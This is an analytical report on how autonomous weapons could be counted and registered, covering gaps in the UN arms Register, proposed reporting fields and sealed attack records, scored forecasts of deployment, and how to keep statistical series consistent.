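The Register took 16 years to name armed drones in both of its aircraft categories. The experts began discussing them in 2006, and in 2013 they advised governments to report them as combat aircraft or attack helicopters. In 2016 they recommended adding "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" to the combat aircraft category, but only those with fixed wings. They postponed adding drones with rotors, partly because they had seen little evidence that anyone was exporting them. In 2022 a group chaired by Muanpuii Saiawi of India agreed to add them, according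 to a United Nations meeting record.

The 2016 experts also discussed "automated versions of conventional arms", but recommended nothing about them.

### Where the weapons would appear

The table applies the Register's present categories to weapons that one state might sell to another.

| What a state exports | Where it appears | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Phalanx gun | Nowhere | Artillery starts at 75 mm, and Phalanx is a 20 mm gun |
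| A frigate with Phalanx aboard | Warships | It counts as one ship |
| A Patriot battery | Nowhere | The missile category excludes ground-to-air missiles |
| Longbow Hellfire missiles | Nowhere | They fly 8 km, and the category starts at 25 km |
| LRASM missiles | Missiles | They fly more than 200 nautical miles |
| Harpy | Probably missiles, possibly combat aircraft | It is an uncrewed aircraft that is also the warhead |
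| A short-range quadcopter with terminal guidance | Arguably attack helicopters | The category requires an aiming system for its weapons |
| A terminal-guidance kit | Nowhere | It is a small computer |

Several of the oldest automatic weapons are therefore missing for reasons unrelated to how they choose targets. The 2016 experts considered lowering the artillery limit to 50 or 35 mm, but Phalanx would still have been too small to qualify.

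Harpy fits the missile category because that category includes "remotely piloted vehicles" with the characteristics of missiles, although nobody pilots a Harpy after launch. A government could also report it as an unmanned combat aircraft. UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* describes loitering munitions without assigning them to a category, and SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* reports that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles. If Israel reported a sale as missiles and the buyer reported it as aircraft, a careless reader could count the same Harpys twice.

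Whether the quadcopter belongs in the Register depends partly on whether an aircraft that crashes into its target is "employing" a weapon. Its terminal guidance might be what qualifies it, since that guidance is arguably the aiming system that the definition requires. But 33,000 guidance kits of the type Auterion announced for Ukraine could cross a border without appearing in the Register.

The Register doesn't record autonomy for any of these weapons. Its form has columns for the importing or exporting state, the number of items, the state of origin and any intermediate location, plus optional remarks. If a government writes "Harpy" in the remarks, a reader who knows the weapon can work out how autonomous it is.

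These gaps also affect other agreements. The Arms Trade Treaty, which 116 states had joined by the end of 2024, uses the Register's seven categories plus small arms. In *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement to the treaty's members, the campaign group Control Arms recalls complaints that the list was too limited and out of date even when governments adopted the treaty. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025) found that most uncrewed vessels also fall outside the Register's categories.

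### Why a tank is easier to register

The Register's main thresholds are physical measurements such as weight, calibre, range and displacement. A battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a main gun of at least 75 mm, so an inspector could settle most disputes by measuring the vehicle, and a government can't change its category by renaming it. Tank reports still vary somewhat, because governments apply their own tests of when a sale takes effect and some report export licences instead of deliveries.

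An inspector looking at a Patriot launcher couldn't see whether its crew had set it to semi-automatic or automatic. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) made the same point about drones in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want a ban on autonomous weapons. They wrote that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and thought governments would find the attempt far too intrusive.

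A software update can also make a whole stock of weapons autonomous at once. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones that follow targets marked by a pilot, and the manufacturer sends out an update that lets the software mark targets too. The army goes from having no autonomous weapons to having 10,000 without acquiring any new drones. An annual report of exports and imports would miss this, because the UN treats a transfer as a movement of equipment together with ownership and control.

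A register could require a new entry for each significant update to a weapon. The December 2025 Geneva draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS already contained a suitable criterion, under which states should review modifications that significantly affect how an existing weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Governments would still have to agree on what is significant.

A bigger problem is that each state would report under its own definition of an autonomous weapon. Under Britain's former definition, the Ministry of Defence could have truthfully reported having none every year while its ships carried Phalanx guns. Another navy with the same gun might have declared dozens. Adding up such reports would combine counts based on different definitions.

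### Names or functions

The simplest remedy is for governments to agree on a list of named weapons, which could include Phalanx, Harpy and Brimstone, and for each owner to report how many it has. Governments could also list exclusions. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that a treaty could name simple devices it does not cover, such as proximity fuses, mines and heat-seeking missiles.

A list of names is easy to check, but private databases already provide one, so a government register would mainly add numbers. The list would also go out of date quickly. Patriot and the Molniya kept their names when they gained new functions, and a new drone would be left out until governments agreed to add it. That could take a long time, as it did for the Register to name drones with rotors.

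The alternative is to record what a weapon can do. The December 2025 draft said that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake by itself. Those limits would make good fields for a form. Here is how an entry for Harpy might look, filled in from public sources:

| Field | Harpy |
|---|---|
| Number held | For the owner to declare (South Korea bought 100 in 1997) |
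| Target profile | Radar signals that match a stored library of hostile radars |
| Does the profile represent people? | No, though a radar's crew may be close to it |
| Search area | Set by the crew before launch, possibly thousands of km² |
| Time limit | Roughly 3 to 9 hours, probably depending on the version |
| Attacks per launch | One |
| Available modes | Autonomous only, as far as is publicly known |
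| Can a person stop it after launch? | Apparently not |
| If it finds no target | Destroys itself over an area chosen beforehand |
| Last change to the targeting software | For the owner to declare |

The form has no box for "autonomous", so readers can apply whichever definition they prefer. The entry is detailed enough for them to include Harpy under the American directive and exclude it under China's lethality proposal. If governments changed their definition in 2030, readers could recount the entries from 2028 without new information. This is a big advantage over a list of names, since most disagreements between the published counts come from being unable to recount in this way.

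But a register needs a rule for which weapons to list. If it lists "autonomous weapons", the dispute over what counts as autonomous returns. A broader rule could cover any weapon whose own sensors can start an attack or steer it to a target after activation. That would include practically every homing missile, and the states with the largest stocks would probably refuse. Governments could instead add the fields to the present Register, but Phalanx and Patriot would still have no entry. The broad rule seems better, perhaps with only two or three fields for short-range missiles, because readers can ignore entries they don't need but can't recover missing ones.

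Even a complete set of entries would not show how crews had used the weapons.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to record individual attacks without publishing them. They designed it to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, so its purpose is to show that a person chose each target. It would work like this:

1. The operator's console records what she saw, her hands on the controls, the commands she gave, and codes that identify her and her commander.
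2. Her government keeps the part of the recording that covers the selection of the target and the order to attack.
3. A device calculates a "hash" of that part, a short code that would be different if anybody changed even one bit of the recording. The device is called a "glass box", because its hardware and software are open to inspection.
4. The glass box stores the hash with the time of the order and sends both to a second box on the weapon, which notes separately when the weapon fires.
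5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes.
6. If somebody alleges that a machine chose the target, the organisation asks the government for the recording. It calculates the hash again, and if the two match, nobody has altered the recording since the attack. The order must also have come before the shot.

To work, a register of autonomous weapons would have to include all remotely operated weapons. In 2024, when around 40 countries had armed drones, *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) repeated a 2013 argument for secure records.

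Such a system would be a much better source for counting uses than anything available now. It would also cover defensive guns like Phalanx, which the proposed treaty would permit under supervision. The video could show whether the operator had looked at the target for two minutes or two seconds, which matters for the argument about people who approve a machine's suggestions.

The design has weaknesses, some of which its inventors acknowledge. It can show that somebody gave an order, but not easily who. It also works best for drones that fly home. A Harpy or a small quadcopter would blow up its own glass box, leaving only the console's record. Worse, the system covers only the weapons it is attached to, so an army that wanted to break the ban would use unregistered ones. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding national intelligence and routine inspections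 of the places where armed forces and companies test, make and store such weapons. A count of sealed records would then be reliable for attacks that people ordered, but least reliable for the attacks that most worry campaigners.

### Secrecy and trade secrets

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. An enemy that knew which radars were in Harpy's library could change their signals, and if it knew the exact time limit, it could switch its radars off and wait.

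The sample entry reveals neither. It names a kind of target but not the library, and its other details come from public sources, several of them advertisements. Governments could also report broad ranges, such as "more than two hours". The 2016 UN experts noted that security concerns sometimes led states to submit incomplete reports, but considered these more useful for building confidence than no report.

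Gubrud and Altmann replied instead that the hashes reveal nothing, since anyone who broke into the treaty organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". But each hash has a time stamp, so a thief could learn when and how often each console had ordered an attack, which a commander in the middle of a war would want to hide. Delaying the inspectors' visits would help.

Companies also have secrets to protect. According to the United Nations transcript, on 4 September 2026, before the Geneva expert group adopted its report, Türkiye entered a reservation that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", or as affecting legitimate research and industry. Türkiye has an obvious interest because the maker of the Kargu-2 is based there, but many others share its concern. The December draft had already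 made even the exchange of practices on legal reviews voluntary and subject to commercial restrictions.

None of the three designs needs source code or training data, so a register could, at least on paper, respect the reservation completely. But the reservation makes entries harder to check for weapons that recognise targets by machine learning. Harpy's target profile can be stated in one sentence, whereas the entry "military lorries" for a trained recogniser describes only what its engineers wanted it to find. Manufacturers could publish test results, such as how often the software selects a bus as a target, without releasing their training images, though they would be choosing the tests.

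Trade is easier to check than domestic production, because the exporter and importer both report the same sale and officials can compare the two reports, whereas only the producing country reports a weapon it builds for itself.

A wider register has little political support. In October 2025, Russia's delegate told a General Assembly committee that his country was sceptical about expanding the Register's scope, according to the United Nations transcript. He complained that others had used it for purposes outside its remit, such as defining arms embargoes. The 2016 experts knew of only two cases in which the Security Council had used the Register's definitions for embargoes.

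Governments that want to report autonomy could start without Russia's agreement. Before drones with rotors had a category, the 2016 experts encouraged states to identify them in the comments column. An exporter of Harpy could use the same column today to write "selects radars by itself; no operator after launch". An exporter of Phalanx could not, because the register has no row for the gun.

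## Forecasts of deployment

Forecasters have had no reliable yearly total of autonomous weapons or strikes to extrapolate from, so most have instead predicted the year in which such weapons will arrive. Whether those predictions were right depends on which weapons count as autonomous.

Two definitions are enough to score most of these predictions. The broad one is the ICRC's, which includes Phalanx and Harpy. The narrow one covers only weapons that use machine learning to find and attack people without supervision, which is roughly what campaigners and journalists mean. Under the broad definition, autonomous weapons had arrived by 1980 at the latest. Under the narrow one, they arrived in 2024 if the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the test near Chasiv Yar is right. Otherwise, the best candidate is the Russian Molniya strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

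### Predictions from 2012 to 2022

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch cited some military and robotics experts who thought fully autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. Under the broad definition, this forecast was wrong when the report came out, because Phalanx had been at sea for 32 years. Human Rights Watch knew about Phalanx but treated it as a precursor to fully autonomous weapons. Under the narrow definition, the experts overestimated the time needed, since the weapons took 12 or 14 years.

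The report's definition makes its forecast harder to score. It includes weapons whose human supervisor has too little influence to matter, and a sailor with seven seconds to overrule a gun is arguably such a supervisor. By November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that "rapidly advancing military technologies" would leave civilians dangerously exposed unless governments acted. Some of the change in tone since 2012 reflects real progress, because nobody then could buy a hundred-dollar computer that recognised lorries.

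The next well-known prediction came from AI and robotics researchers in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which has more than 34,000 signatures. The letter predicted that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible, "practically if not legally", "within years, not decades", but not that anyone would deploy them.

The letter opens with the broad definition, under which its forecast would be 35 years late. The full text, which Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduces, then narrows the definition with examples. It includes armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria, and excludes "cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones for which humans make all targeting decisions". Under the narrower definition, the forecast was right, whether the first such attack came nine or eleven years later. Such a weapon may have been feasible by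 2021 if the Kargu-2 could do what its maker had advertised, but ICRC (2023) contrasts that claim with the maker's later denial. However, "years, not decades" has no end date, so the forecast could hardly have failed before 2035.

In about 2022, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, similarly predicted in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* that use and proliferation were likely "in the near future". This prediction was also decades late under the broad definition and probably right under the narrow one.

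After the Libya story, *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), predicted many more weapons like the Kargu in a "fuzzy gray zone between automation and autonomy". This forecast avoided the problem of classifying weapons by predicting that many would be hard to classify. It has held up very well, but it is nearly impossible to score because the article gives no test for when a weapon leaves the zone.

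### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms ask people for probabilities and later settle each question as yes or no. Question writers must therefore decide what counts as a yes, and their criteria differ widely.

The Metaculus question *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* attracted 124 forecasters, who put the chance at 38 percent when it closed. It resolved "no" in January 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*. Their Brier score, a common measure that squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (0 for "no", 1 for "yes"), was 0.14. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent gets 0.25, so they did moderately well.

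The article says the result was close because "slaughterbots", small drones that hunt people, are now a regular feature of the war in Ukraine. But armies could send such drones after soldiers every day without anyone using one to assassinate a particular person. An assassin has also already chosen the victim, so under the American directive a drone sent to find one named man would probably be semi-autonomous, for the same reason as a missile sent to find one ship. If Metaculus had used that definition, it is hard to see what could have resolved the question "yes".

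RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) used the ICRC's definition and counted only drones that operated autonomously during an attack on a person. Someone with the authority to speak for the military also had to acknowledge the attack. Each condition is reasonable, but together they made the question mostly about whether the Pentagon would admit to such an attack. An administrator later voided the question, so nobody received a score.

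Questions about announcements are easier to settle. In July 2018, Anthony (2018) asked in *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge* how many leading firms would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The community's forecast was 6.23 and the answer was 2. Metaculus' *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?* resolved "no" after forecasters had given it a 17 percent chance. These results are evidence about the politics of the subject, but not about deployment.

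The open forecasting question closest to the usual meaning of deployment is from Metaculus (2025), which asks when a G-20 country will field lethal AI weapons that are fully autonomous, with nobody in the loop. The 17 forecasters gave a median date of May 2031, with half of the probability between April 2029 and July 2037. South Korea, a G-20 member, bought 100 Harpys in 1997, and nobody is in the loop after a Harpy takes off. If the question left out the word "AI", the event would already have happened, about three decades before the median date.

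If "AI" means machine learning, Russia may have fielded such a weapon by the time of the Zaporizhzhia strike, almost three years before the forecasters' middle range begins. The classification is arguable because an operator seems to have chosen the target, a petrol station. Ukraine's drones don't count toward the forecast because Ukraine isn't in the G-20.

| Forecast | Prediction | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
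|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | In 20 to 30 years | Overtaken 32 years earlier | At least 6 to 8 years too late |
| Open letter, 2015 | Feasible within years | Overtaken 35 years earlier | Right |
| Founders Pledge, about 2022 | Likely in the near future | Overtaken | Probably right |
| Metaculus, assassination | 38 percent by 2025 | "No" on the record | "No" on the record |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021 | Voided | No score | No score |
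| Metaculus, G-20 country, 2025 | Median of May 2031 | Overtaken by the late 1990s | Arguably overtaken in 2026 |

On Manifold, where people bet play money, the question *Will a fully autonomous military drone cost less than $1000 by 2028?* stood at 66 percent. The drone must fly at least 20 km with a payload of at least 1 kg and work without a radio link. But a person may choose its target beforehand, its way of identifying targets may be "arbitrarily simple", and "certain cruise missiles count". Under American policy, many such weapons would count as semi-autonomous. The drone also need not have been used in combat.

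Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* stood at 11 percent. It counts only systems built on large models like those behind chatbots, and excludes "legacy & simple ML", including the standard image recognition that most drones use. This exclusion is an example of the AI effect, since in 2015 a drone that recognised tanks with a neural network would clearly have counted as military AI. A strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia would not count. A strike that software carries out while a person watches would, so in that respect the question is broader than Anthropic's "fully autonomous". The gap between 66 and 11 percent reflects the different criteria and deadlines at least as much as views of the technology, and only a handful of people had traded in either market.

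Disputed evidence can also lead to a forecast being canceled. Manifold's *Will autonomous drone swarms kill over a thousand soldiers* requires at least five drones acting in concert, and its creator will cancel the question if credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Cancellation is likely, given how hard it is to prove what mode a drone was in.

A narrower definition of autonomous weapons makes a treaty banning them more likely. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021) covers a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. The forecast fell from 11 percent in a late-2024 Metaculus listing to 5 percent in October 2025. But a ban on weapons with China's five characteristics would not require the United States to give up any weapon it has. Manifold's *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?* was restricted to new treaties,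 to avoid a dispute over whether those on mines and cluster bombs already counted. Commenters still argued about cruise missiles and SADARM, an American munition that looks for tanks by itself. If mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons, as the ICRC has suggested, a treaty banning one kind of autonomous weapon has existed since 1997.

### Official plans for 2027

Governments have published large targets, but these are mostly targets for drones.

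The American Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it needs legislation first, and that the Pentagon plans to name its choice of commander by 7 January. The article also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on a "shift to autonomy" and a new generation of "autonomous warfighters". But the command's mission is to build unmanned capabilities, which need not be autonomous, so it could succeed without any autonomous weapons.

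Some sources use "autonomous" interchangeably with "drone" or "unmanned". *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) has a headline about drones but reports a request for money to expand "autonomous and robotic systems". *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) has a headline about "autonomous systems" but covers an office that manages "unmanned" ones. Using the $50 billion to forecast the number of autonomous weapons in the directive's sense would require knowing what share of it will buy software that picks targets, and the request as reported doesn't give that share.

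Ukraine aims to produce 20 million drones a year, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports a plan to raise daily production of long-range drones from about 300. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones already account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). None of these figures separates drones that choose their own targets from drones that people fly.

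Ukraine's official forecast of autonomous weapon deployment would be zero. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine says it fields no system able to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's description of software that marks a target and steers the dive.

Russia's spending plan is known only through Ukraine. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's account of captured documents on 2027 spending for jet drones and loitering munitions, with a headline figure of $12 billion. "Loitering munition" is closer to "autonomous weapon" than "drone" is, but it covers weapons with an operator as well as those without.

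The best forecast of what worries campaigners may be another Metaculus question, on whether slaughterbots will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. The forecast probability was 68 percent in December 2024 and 80 percent in October 2025, and Founders Pledge put it at 75 percent in 2026. The question uses a narrow definition of the weapon and counts deaths, but police would still have to establish that software, rather than a pilot using a fibre-optic cable, had chosen the victims.

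### An invented example

Suppose armies had 100 types of weapon with some automatic targeting in 2016 and 200 in 2026, and two compilers count how many of these same weapons are autonomous. The first counts 60 percent in 2016, then adopts a stricter definition and counts 20 percent in 2026, so her tally falls from 60 to 40. The second moves from a strict definition to a loose one and counts 20 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in 2026, so his tally grows sixfold, from 20 to 120.

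A forecaster who had predicted in 2016 that the number would double was right about the weapons, and would look wrong on both lists.

The fall is more suspicious than the rise because, under a fixed definition, it would require at least 20 of the original 60 types to have left service or lost their autonomous mode. The rise could have happened without a change of definition, since the total would go from 20 to 120 if all 100 new types were autonomous. A recount is therefore needed to tell how much of a rise is real.

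Suppose the second compiler finds that 50 of the 2016 weapons meet his loose definition and 45 of the 2026 weapons meet the strict one.

| Definition | 2016 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict throughout | 20 | 45 | 2.25-fold |
| Loose throughout | 50 | 120 | 2.4-fold |
| Strict, then loose, as published | 20 | 120 | 6-fold |

The number of autonomous weapons has grown by a factor of 2.4 under either definition. Switching definitions also multiplied the 2016 figure by 2.5, so the combined increase is sixfold.

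### How to repair a series

Anyone counting autonomous weapons should choose one definition and publish whether it includes a few difficult cases, such as a Phalanx in automatic mode, an AMRAAM fired at one aircraft and a Harpy launched at one known radar. Readers can learn more about the definition from these decisions than from its wording. Applying the definition consistently matters more than which one is chosen, as long as some weapons meet it.

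When the definition has to change, the compiler should recount the old years and publish both series, as in the table. The recount also has to separate changes in weapon use from changes in what the public knows about it. The public did not learn of the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar until June 2026. A forecasting question on whether a drone would, by the end of 2024, kill someone it had chosen itself would have resolved "no", perhaps wrongly. Each entry therefore needs the dates of both the event and its publication. Forecasting platforms could settle such questions at the deadline and again two or three years later, and should not rely on official confirmation alone.

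It is better still to forecast something that doesn't depend on the word "autonomous". Some candidates are:

- the longest time a weapon in service can search before it strikes;
- the largest area it can search;
- the time between the last human input and the impact;
- the share of strikes in which no person chose the target.

Engineers can measure the first three, but the last requires a rule for what counts as choosing, such as a person marking the object on a screen or assigning one particular site. People will argue about that rule too, but over a few borderline strikes rather than whole families of weapons.

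Forecasts of features should probably also cover only a short period. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone project, told a Kyiv forum that technology at the front can change within months. She called for engineering forecasts of Russian developments six months to a year ahead.

Ukraine could estimate the share of strikes in which software chose the target more easily than most countries, because it already verifies hits before awarding points to units. Officials could draw 400 hits at random and ask for each drone's log as well as the video. If software had chosen the target in 40 of them, the true share would probably lie between 7 and 13 percent. If they found none, the share would probably be below 0.75 percent, but that could still be thousands of strikes in a million hits. Somebody outside the units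 would have to draw the sample, since a commander who could pick the hits might leave out those that raise legal questions.
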